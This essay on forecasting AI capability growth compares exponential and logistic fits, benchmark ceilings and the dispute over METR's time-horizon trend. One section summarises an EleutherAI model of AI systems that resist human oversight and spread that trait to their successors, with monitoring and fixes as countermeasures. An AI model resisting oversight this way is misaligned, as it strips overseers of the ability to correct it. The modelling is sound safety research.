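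A policy can prevent the growth rate of AI capability from crossing a threshold while delaying when its level crosses one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models explosive growth in AI research and diverts part of the automated workforce to other uses, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only postpones the explosion. With the model's central values, diverting a share that rises with capability, reaching 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times, turns the explosion into exponential growth. Capability would still cross every level threshold, but its growth rate would stop rising.

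### EleutherAI's 10% line

No published model appears to test both an exponential and a logistic curve against the same fixed deviation threshold. A model by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, is useful for the related problem of what to do when the threshold is arbitrary.

The model concerns the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is uncooperative, meaning that it resists human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. The model tracks the uncooperative share, q, which starts at 5% and changes according to

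q′ = γ(F_u/F − q)

F_u/F is the uncooperative fraction of newly produced labour, and γ, set at 1.75, measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. The uncooperative share, q, moves towards F_u/F, which depends on how often cooperative systems produce uncooperative ones by accident, how well uncooperative systems reproduce themselves, and how much misbehaviour developers find and fix. With EleutherAI's central estimates, q levels off at about 25%.

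EleutherAI classes a run as high-risk if q exceeds 10%, and admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also considers the model less informative above 10%, because the model omits what might happen once uncooperative systems are numerous, such as open conflict with cooperative ones. The 25% forecast is in this less reliable range.

EleutherAI deals with the arbitrariness partly by reporting when q crosses a second threshold, at 20%. On the central path, q crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour becomes equal to human labour. It crosses 20% more than five years after that point and never crosses 30%. EleutherAI also varies the uncertain settings, and the outcome is good in 35% of these sampled runs. In 12% of the high-risk runs, q never reaches 20%.

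It then finds that any one of four changes would keep q below 10% in the long run: roughly halving the accidental production of uncooperative systems, giving them a 30% reproductive disadvantage, tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone can lower the long-run value of q only to about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found, so it could meet a 10% limit but never a 5% one.

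The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not by the calendar. It therefore implies that if AI labour stopped growing before it reached ten times human labour, q would stay fixed at a value below 10%. That would be an artefact of the model, since developers would keep replacing old systems. EleutherAI lists the fixed link between replacement and growth among the model's limitations.

In other models, the threshold follows from the equations. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a person who relies on AI and falls below a critical level of skill keeps losing skill, even though a stable high-skill state still exists. The modellers don't choose that level, so nobody can accuse them of picking a convenient number, but it is only as reliable as the equations behind it.

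### Changing the scale

Converting scores to a different scale doesn't change the crossing date, as long as the conversion keeps scores in the same order. An AI system reaches a horizon of 167 hours when it reaches 10,020 minutes, or 13.3 doublings from one minute. But the conversion does change the shape of the curve, which a forecast extends into the future.

A logistic in hours and a logistic in log hours are different curves, even if they have the same ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, a logistic in hours has its inflection point at 500 hours. A logistic in the number of doublings from one minute has it halfway up the logarithmic scale, at about 4 hours. Counting doublings from one second instead moves the inflection point to 32 minutes, unless the analyst also estimates a lower limit for the curve.

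The two curves also give different crossing times. If both start at 12 hours with a current doubling time of four months, the logistic in hours crosses 167 hours after 16 months, and the logistic in log hours, with its zero at one minute, crosses after 19 months. With a ceiling of 200 hours, they cross after 24 and 35 months, respectively.

If the logarithm of hours follows a logistic curve, doublings get faster until the inflection point and slower afterwards. A series whose doublings have recently sped up is therefore compatible with the early part of such a curve, though the speed-up counts against a logistic in hours, on which doublings only get slower. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons, and the same choice between hours and log hours arises there.

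### Benchmarks with a maximum score

Most benchmarks report a percentage of correct answers, so the score must level off whether or not capability does. In one simple case, the result is exactly logistic. Suppose that an underlying capability S grows exponentially, S = S₀e^(rt), and that the benchmark converts it to a score

B = S/(S + k)

where k is the capability that earns 50%. Dividing the top and bottom by S gives

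B = 1 / (1 + (k/S₀)e^(−rt))

This is a logistic curve with growth rate r and a ceiling of 1, or 100%. The ceiling comes entirely from the scoring. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* uses the same derivation for plant growth, and notes that a different conversion, 1 − e^(−βS), turns the same exponential into a reversed Gompertz curve. The shape of the slowdown can therefore also come from how the test is scored.

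METR's success curve is a conversion of this kind. When its slope β is 1, the chance of success on a task of length L is h/(h + L), where h is the time horizon. Suppose h is now one hour and doubles every four months. The success rate on one-hour tasks is then 50% at the start, 80% after eight months, 94% after sixteen and 98.5% after twenty-four. Over the final eight months, the horizon quadruples from 16 to 64 hours, but the success rate rises by only about four points.

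An analyst can reverse the conversion, because S/k = B/(1 − B). A rise from 98% to 99% therefore means S has roughly doubled. On a 200-question benchmark, however, that rise is two questions, and a few errors in the answer key would hide it. Logistic capability growth would produce a flattening score on an uncapped scale, but exponential growth also produces one on this capped scale. Telling the two kinds of growth apart takes harder questions, which the systems still often get wrong.

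Fogelson and colleagues suggest why benchmark scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training computation. Their simplified account assumes that an answer consists of many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces), that all of them must be right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. As computation increases, the error rate per token falls towards zero and the score rises towards 100%. In this account, each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation, and the error rate can keep halving without limit even though the score cannot exceed 100%.

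The appropriate measure depends on what people need. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code at regular intervals and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The correct share cannot exceed 100%, so further gains in capability eventually make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at an acceptable error rate, and benefits from every increase in that length.

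A cap can also make a threshold impossible to cross. Park and colleagues limit their ratio of AI to expert scores to 1. GPT-4 already had the maximum ratio on the medical exam in 2023, so later systems could not improve on it. Their threshold of 0.85 is below the cap, but a threshold above expert level could not be crossed on this scale, however capable AI became.

### What a doubling of the time horizon means

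The time horizon has no maximum, but equal doublings might still represent unequal gains in ability. METR's success curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, the same for every AI system. Their fuller model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to resemble each other.

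The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To test the curve on data it had not been fitted to, Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two models' success curves are nearly the same as those from the straight line.

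The flat stretch does not overturn METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. Each doubling on METR's chart therefore seems to represent roughly the same gain in ability. But between 2 and 30 minutes, METR's horizons are a less reliable measure of the length of task a system can complete half the time.

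The conversion from difficulty to time matters more for a forecast, because METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line relating difficulty to time continues beyond that, and it could again have a flat or steep stretch for longer tasks. A forecast of when AI will reach a 167-hour horizon therefore extrapolates both the growth of ability and the relation between difficulty and time.

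Suppose that AI ability improves at a constant pace and the horizon, starting at 12 hours, initially doubles every four months. If the doubling time stays at four months, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 15 months. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as a doubling below 30 hours, reaching 167 hours takes 25 months, because the horizon's doubling time rises to eight months after it passes 30 hours. An analyst might mistake this slowdown for an approaching ceiling, even though AI is still improving at the same pace.

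## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A ceiling slows a logistic curve from the very start, so in principle an analyst could detect it long before the curve levels off. In practice the effect is too small to measure until the curve has come a good part of the way. Dividing the logistic solution by the exponential one, with the same r and C₀, gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / [1 + (C₀/K)(e^(rt) − 1)]

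The ratio between the two curves depends on how the exponential's level, C₀e^(rt), compares with the ceiling K. When the exponential is at 1% of the ceiling, the logistic is about 1% lower than the exponential, and at 10% it is about 9% lower. At the inflection point, the logistic is at half the ceiling and the exponential has almost reached it, so the exponential is still only about twice the logistic.

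If C₀ is small compared with the ceiling, the logistic falls below the exponential by about the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. A logistic curve at 20% of its ceiling is about 20% below the exponential. A single measurement accurate only to within 20% therefore shows no sign of the ceiling until the curve has reached about 20% of it.

METR's time horizons are much less precise than that. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so an exponential forecast of 640 minutes, twice METR's estimate, would have fallen within it. A logistic curve does not drop to half the exponential that matches its early growth until its inflection point, so an estimate this imprecise would not distinguish the two curves before then.

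### What refitting absorbs

Several measurements are better than one because independent errors partly average out, and because a ceiling causes a growing shortfall below the exponential, which random errors rarely imitate. But the comparison so far assumes that the analyst knows the true r and C₀. Normally both have to be estimated from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can reproduce much of a logistic's early bend.

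In the earlier example, a score starts at 1, doubles every four months at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. Suppose an analyst measures it every four months and fits an exponential by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms of the scores.

| Months of data | Share of ceiling reached | Largest gap from the refitted exponential | Size of the bend, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
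| 24 | 6% | 2% | 0.1 |
| 36 | 34% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 40 | 51% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 44 | 67% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 48 | 80% | 47% | 2.7 |

The logistic curve falls below the original exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. After 24 months this gap is 6%, and refitting the exponential shrinks it to less than 2%. After 36 months the gap is 34%, and refitting shrinks it to 15% by lengthening the doubling time only from 4 months to 4.2.

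The last column assumes that each measurement is as uncertain as METR's for Opus 4.5 and that the errors are independent. Researchers usually want an effect of about two standard errors before they believe it. The bend becomes that large only after month 44, when the score is more than two-thirds of the way to its ceiling. To see it by month 36, the analyst would need about ten times as many measurements. METR could detect a bend somewhat more easily than the table implies, because part of its error comes from the choice of tasks. That part affects all AI systems similarly, so it partly cancels out of the trend.

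Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the number of home solar installations in Catalonia. The exponential, fitted to data up to June 2023, has a growth rate of 0.955 a year (a doubling time of 8.7 months). The logistic, fitted to data up to May 2024, has a growth rate of 1.46 a year (a doubling time of 5.7 months). The logistic's inflection point is at the end of January 2023, so the data used for the exponential already included some of the slowdown, which lowered its fitted growth rate.

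### Many ceilings fit the same data

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the data. The ceiling of a logistic is barely identifiable from early data, and Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, show why. Far below its ceiling, a logistic with its inflection point at time T is approximately

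C(t) ≈ K e^(−rT) e^(rt)

In the formula for early logistic growth, the ceiling K and the inflection time T appear only in the product K e^(−rT). Doubling K and moving T one doubling time later leaves this product, and so the early curve, unchanged. Early measurements can therefore determine the growth rate r and the product, but not K.

Faranda and colleagues add that estimating the ceiling K exponentially amplifies any error in the growth rate r. Even if an analyst knew that the inflection point comes ten doublings after the start, overestimating r by 5% would raise the estimated ceiling by about 41%.

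Even after the data begin to show the bend, a change in the growth rate r can still offset a change in the ceiling K. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, two other curves stay within 4% of the true one for the first 24 months. One is a logistic with a ceiling of 300 and a doubling time of 3.9 months, and the other is an exponential with a doubling time of 4.05 months. If the threshold is 500, the true curve crosses it after 40 months and the exponential after 36, but the logistic with the lower ceiling never does.

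Because many curves fit the early data well, random errors in the last few points largely determine which one fits best. If those points lie below the trend, the best fit has a low ceiling; if they lie above it, no finite ceiling fits better than an exponential, and the estimate of K grows without limit. Sandberg and colleagues report that fitted ceilings tend to be about twice the latest value, and that fitted inflection points tend to fall close to the date of the forecast. These are the same error, since a logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Someone who repeated the fit every year might conclude each time that growth was about to slow.

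Some S-curves, like the one mentioned earlier, stay exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post, attributes the difficulty to having to estimate the strength of a damping term that may be invisible in the initial data.

### How much of the curve is enough

Debecker and Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

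That estimate is fairly good, but it may not settle whether the curve crosses a threshold. If such a fit put the ceiling on AI's time horizon at 200 hours, the range would be 160 to 240 hours, so the ceiling could be above or below the 167-hour threshold.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) looks back on more than 15,000 of his own fits and warns that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Modis correctly replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which means the expected error was at least 18%.

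In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook generated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random noise. He then tried to estimate the ceiling from 16 points at a time, each time using data that extended further up the curve.

| Data extend to | Range of fitted ceilings |
|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | The software found no solution |
| 50% | The software found no solution |
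| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Cook's test makes the early data especially hard to fit, because the noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the ceiling, which is larger than the curve itself over most of the first range. But more data of the same kind don't solve the problem. A reader who commented on the post tried 10,000 early points with a different statistical method and got the growth rate to within about 10%, but only poor estimates of the ceiling and the date of the inflection point. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, refitted a curve as each new simulated point arrived and got the right answer only once the data began to level off.

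### Epidemics

The total number of cases in an epidemic usually follows an S-curve, and it levels off within months, so forecasters soon find out whether they were right. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refits a Richards curve to the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, which turned on about 24 May:

| Data up to | Fitted final number of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
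| 27 May | 244 | 221–268 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
| 2 June | 250 | 246–253 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

The first estimate was too low, and its interval just missed the final figure. The estimate settled about a week after the turning point. These errors are only about 10%, which is good for this problem, but even the first fit used data up to the turning point.

Forecasts from before the peak are much less certain. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of COVID-19 under lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. In the model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Lockdown stops the epidemic only if

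R₀ p/(p + q) < 1

where R₀ is the number of people whom each infected person would infect without any measures. If confinement is too weak for that, growth slows anyway, then continues exponentially at a lower rate until the virus runs short of people to infect. The two cases look alike while the curve is bending. The fit gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, and its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

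The peak came around 18 April, which shows how little the bend in the data determined what followed. The 26% figure was not necessarily wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, just after the last data in the fit. A logistic fitted to the same bend would have produced a ceiling regardless, since a logistic can slow down only by approaching one. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free artificial data from a case in which lockdown fails. The growth phase was still compatible with a wide range of futures, including a 3% chance that lockdown would succeed.

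A logistic curve can fit past data closely and still give an unreliable forecast of the final total. Faranda and colleagues fitted logistic curves to French Covid-19 case counts for March 2020, leaving out a few days at a time. The usual measure of fit, R², stayed above 0.99 throughout, while the predicted totals changed greatly. Changing a count at the beginning or in the middle made little difference. But when they replaced the last count with random values that typically differed from it by 20%, the forecasts for Britain, then early in its epidemic, spread too widely to be useful. The forecasts for Italy, which was further along, spread less.

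Some forecasts made before the turning point are correct. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly placed the turning point three days later. By contrast, a Richards curve in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (2020) projected a final total of 1,760,569 American cases, but the country went on to report many times that number.

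### Ceilings set too low

The best-known logistic forecast failed in the same direction. In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, Pearl and Reed (1920) fitted a logistic to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of about 197 million people. That was roughly twice the 1910 population of 92 million, as Sandberg and colleagues would expect.

According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025), Pearl and Reed's approach described the American population well up to 1930. Growth was unusually slow in the 1930s, and the next refit lowered the estimated ceiling when it should have raised it. Pearl, Reed and Kish published that refit in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), and Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940* gives its ceiling as about 180 million. A much later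 fit, in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, gives a ceiling more than twice as high.

| Censuses used | Fitted ceiling (millions) | Population at the last of them (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–1910 | 197 | 92 |
| 1790–1940 | 180 | 132 |
| 1790–2000 | 443 | 281 |

The population passed both earlier ceilings during the 1960s and reached 309 million by 2010, according to LibreTexts' *United States Population Chart*. Thirty more years of data made the estimate worse because growth slowed in the last decade of the series, and a slow final decade looks like an approaching ceiling. In 1940, Pearl and his colleagues declined to speculate even about the population in 1950.

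A more recent case is solar power, for which the International Energy Agency publishes projections of new capacity in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual additions. In edition after edition, projected additions level off or decline from the year of publication, while actual additions keep growing. The agency calls these projections scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but readers have often used them as forecasts. The essay describes a similar pattern in United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly show the decline slowing from the date of the projection, while actual rates keep falling.

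Astral Codex Ten picked these examples to mock forecasts that set a ceiling too early, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. It also concedes that growth eventually ends, and that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling recently. The Catalan solar data may be another case of a real ceiling. Callau-Boix and colleagues put the ceiling at 118,600 home installations, about 15% above the 102,858 in place by May 2024. (They give the margin as 6%, but the total they use for comparison includes larger, non-residential systems.) Their data run more than a year past the inflection point, and they say a good estimate is impossible without such data. Even so, their fit assumes a constant number of potential buyers.

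### Hubbert's forecast of American oil output

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when oil production in the United States would peak. The ceiling on cumulative output, all the oil extracted so far, is the total amount recoverable. If cumulative output follows a logistic curve, annual production peaks at the inflection point, when half of the recoverable oil has been extracted.

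Hubbert took the total from estimates of how much oil the United States would ever yield, not from the growth of production. With a total of 150 billion barrels, he put the peak at about 1965, and with 200 billion, at about 1970. Production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 had fallen to about 5 million.

Errors in estimating the total recoverable oil, K, had little effect on Hubbert's predicted date for the peak in US production, because the date of a logistic's inflection point varies only with the logarithm of K. Raising the total by a third delays the peak by just 0.4 of a doubling time. Even so, the date that proved right came from the higher of his two totals.

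After 2008, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Production rose again and passed its 1970 record in 2018. Hubbert had estimated how much oil people could recover with the methods and prices he had in mind, and his total stopped being a ceiling when those changed. Sandberg and colleagues point out that forecasts of a peak in world oil production, made in the same way, have failed.

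For about fifty years, though, Hubbert's forecast was far more accurate than his method would have been without an outside estimate of the total. When the ceiling K is known, a logistic is about as easy to fit as an exponential, because only the slope and starting point of the straight line ln(C/(K − C)) remain unknown. Knowing the growth rate r independently also helps, because a lower r can then no longer account for the bend in the data. Sandberg and colleagues recommend both remedies.

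The outside information can also be about when growth slows. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* fits curves to the Zika epidemic in Brazil, where the estimated final size settled only after the turning point. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. Fixing the turning point at an assumed date made the estimates of the final size converge, and the estimates were better when the assumed date was closer to the real one.

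Astral Codex Ten draws the same lesson from the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, ending with the ramjet, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A good engineer could have worked out the ramjet's limit from its physics, without looking at the trend. Modis likewise asks forecasters to identify what is multiplying and what limited resource it competes for before they fit a logistic, though he also accepts a good fit to a large section of the curve as evidence.

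*Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that the final size of an outbreak can remain highly uncertain even if the forecaster knows the exact infection and recovery rates, because chance strongly affects who infects whom.

How precise an independent estimate has to be also depends on the question. Hubbert's two totals differed by a third and gave peaks only five years apart. But if he had asked when cumulative output would pass 175 billion barrels, he could have calculated a date only from the higher total, because under the lower one output would never reach that level.

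## The dispute over METR's time-horizon curve

The dispute over METR's data has mostly been about curve fitting, because nobody has an estimate of the longest task AI could ever complete that is comparable to Hubbert's estimate of how much oil there was to extract. METR fitted an exponential in 2025. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and argued that growth might soon level off. Newer AI systems then passed that sigmoid's ceiling, but growth could still level off at a higher one.

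### METR's case for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of 12 frontier systems released between 2019 and 2025. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). They also tried linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. For example, linear growth from GPT-2's two seconds to the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3 would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 73 minutes, but METR measured about five.

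They decided against curves with more parameters because, with so few systems, an extra parameter would be more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. They considered a logistic curve, among others. Its early part looks very similar to an exponential, they write, and without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

METR chose the exponential because it was the simplest curve that fitted, and did not claim to have ruled out a ceiling. The high R² doesn't rule one out either, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling would produce an R² just as high.

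Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of levelling off. In the original data, o3 lies above the long-run trend by a margin unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). They also checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks, scoring each task on 16 features that make real work harder, such as unclear feedback, limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group.

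That result covers only a narrow range of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. AI could have stopped improving at work that messy without METR's tasks showing it.

METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems from open-source projects. The horizons again grew exponentially, with a doubling time of around 70 days. This is reasonable evidence that growth wasn't levelling off, but the doubling time is unreliable because it comes from only six systems and the time estimates for the easiest problems were far too low. METR's own testers took an average of 33 minutes on problems estimated to take about 4. Such underestimates make the weaker systems look worse than they were, and so make growth look faster.

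### A sigmoid through METR's horizons

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. In the notation used so far, γ is the ceiling K and δ₁ is the growth rate r, while δ₂ fixes the date of the inflection point. That makes three parameters, compared with two for METR's exponential.

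The best-fitting sigmoid has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons, is 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in square minutes, because square hours would imply errors larger than the horizons. Their square roots give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

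Ge and colleagues conclude that recent progress lies on the nearly straight middle part of an S-curve. They suggest this is because the basic abilities of language models stopped improving quickly, and training models to reason step by step then kept progress going for a while.

The text does not give the ceiling's height, but it can be estimated fairly well from the other numbers. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If the inflection came on 6 June 2025 and the curve passes exactly through OpenAI's o1 (39 minutes, December 2024) and GPT-5 (137 minutes, August 2025), the ceiling is 219 minutes, or about 3.6 hours.

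The error alone puts an upper limit on the curve's ceiling. With 15 systems and a mean squared error of 27.37, the squared errors add up to 411, so the curve can't be off by more than 20 minutes for any system. It was therefore at 157 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out, and lower than that at the inflection two months earlier. The ceiling is twice the value at the inflection, so it must be below 5 hours 14 minutes.

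A ceiling of 3.6 hours would rule out a horizon of one working day. Even the upper limit is less than a thirtieth of the 167-hour working month, so on this curve AI never comes close to the threshold that Kwa and colleagues expected it to cross around 2029.

Ge and colleagues call the increase "plateauing or possibly linear". The distinction matters because linear growth has no ceiling and so eventually crosses every threshold. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon rose by about 12 minutes a month. At that pace, it would reach 167 hours about 68 years after GPT-5.

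### Minutes or logarithms

The large difference in error between the two curves depends on measuring error in minutes. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, where missing by a factor of two counts the same for every system. In minutes, predicting double the actual horizon is an error of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and a thirtieth of a minute or less for GPT-2. Squaring these errors makes the GPT-5 error count about 17 million times as much.

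Which curve fits best therefore depends on the newest systems. METR's squared errors total about 5,100, and a 71-minute error on one recent system would be enough to account for that.

The sigmoid incurs almost no penalty for fitting the early systems badly. The curve through o1 and GPT-5 has an early doubling time of about 83 days, compared with METR's 207, so its values shrink very quickly going back in time. The next table compares it with METR's measurements on the original tasks.

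| AI system | METR's horizon | Sigmoid | Gap (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 s | 0.00006 s | 0.03 | about 32,000 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 0.25 min | 5.1 | 22 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.8 min | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 min | 8.3 min | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 min | 11.2 min | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 min | 28.8 min | 0.2 | 1.0 |

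The sigmoid underestimates GPT-2's time horizon by a factor of about 32,000, but this adds only a thousandth of a square minute to its total squared error of 411. If the errors were measured in logarithms, the sigmoid's error on GPT-2 alone would be far larger than the total error of METR's line across all the systems.

Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. For GPT-5 on the enlarged task suite, that interval is six hours wide, so the difference between missing by 5 minutes and missing by 18 means very little. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated across systems, which makes the shape of the trend more certain than any single horizon. But Ge and colleagues give no interval for the inflection date, so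 it is hard to tell whether the bend is more than noise.

The sigmoid does follow METR's horizons closely from May 2024 onwards, though, even in relative terms, and someone forecasting the next two years might reasonably care more about the systems released since then than about GPT-2. An analyst who thinks AI development changed character around 2024 could make a respectable argument for a sigmoid by dropping the older systems altogether. But that argument would rest on about a dozen systems released over a year and a half, and the apparent slowdown would rest on only the last few of them.

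Whether the fitted curve has an inflection at all probably also depends on whether it is fitted to minutes or to their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic can only bend downwards, but METR's data bend upwards because the doubling time has shortened since 2024. A logistic would therefore fit the logarithms best with a ceiling so high that the curve is practically an exponential, and its inflection point would lie far in the future.

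### What the two papers claim

Citing Appendix D.1 of METR's paper, Ge and colleagues write that METR had fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and used this to rule out a plateau soon. This is wrong as a description of METR's current position. In the current version of the paper, Appendix D covers the mistakes that AI systems make, and Appendix H.1 discusses other curves. There, METR reports no sigmoid fit and no inflection date, and says that a plateau is essentially impossible to predict, which is close to the opposite of ruling one out. Ge and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, so they may have been describing an earlier version.

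The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But METR extends the simpler curve and lists reasons why the trend might change, while Ge and colleagues want forecasters to take a plateau as seriously as exponential growth.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves were fitted to minimise different things.

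Besides the single sigmoid, Ge and colleagues fitted a model with separate components for basic ability and reasoning. The exponential form of this model includes METR's curve as a limiting case, so the best version of it should match METR's horizons at least as closely as that curve does. But its mean squared error is 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they fitted it to the passes and failures on individual tasks rather than to the horizons. The single sigmoid has the lowest error partly because they chose its parameters to minimise that error.

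A later version became a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Position* has a firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. It also calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Exponential forecasts are fragile, but that is a reason to doubt both curves, and it does not establish the subtitle's stronger claim.

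### The next systems

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. None of the curves fitted to the older data had predicted anything close to that.

METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, a factor of 1.56. A fair test therefore multiplies the older predictions by about the same amount.

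| Horizon in February 2026 | Original tasks (hours) | Scaled to the enlarged suite (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of Kwa and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Sigmoid through o1 and GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Straight line through o1 and GPT-5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Ceiling of that sigmoid | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Highest ceiling the reported error allows | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12.0 |

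The exponential in the first row is calculated backward from the mid-2029 date for a 167-hour horizon, using a doubling time of 207 days. The Opus 4.6 figure includes METR's downward correction of March 2026, but GPT-5's 214 minutes does not, so the scaling, if anything, favors the older predictions.

Opus 4.6 alone would not be enough to reject the sigmoid, because the confidence interval for its horizon starts at 5 hours, below the scaled ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence. Its horizon of at least 16 hours is almost three times that ceiling and almost twice the highest ceiling that the reported error allows. Unless METR's measurements of recent systems are badly off, the ceiling and the June 2025 inflection point are both wrong.

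The 15 systems end with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and omit Claude Opus 4.5. METR had published a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January, about 100 minutes above the 219-minute ceiling. Most of that gap could have come from the enlarged task suite, so the result was a reason for caution about the ceiling but did not yet refute it.

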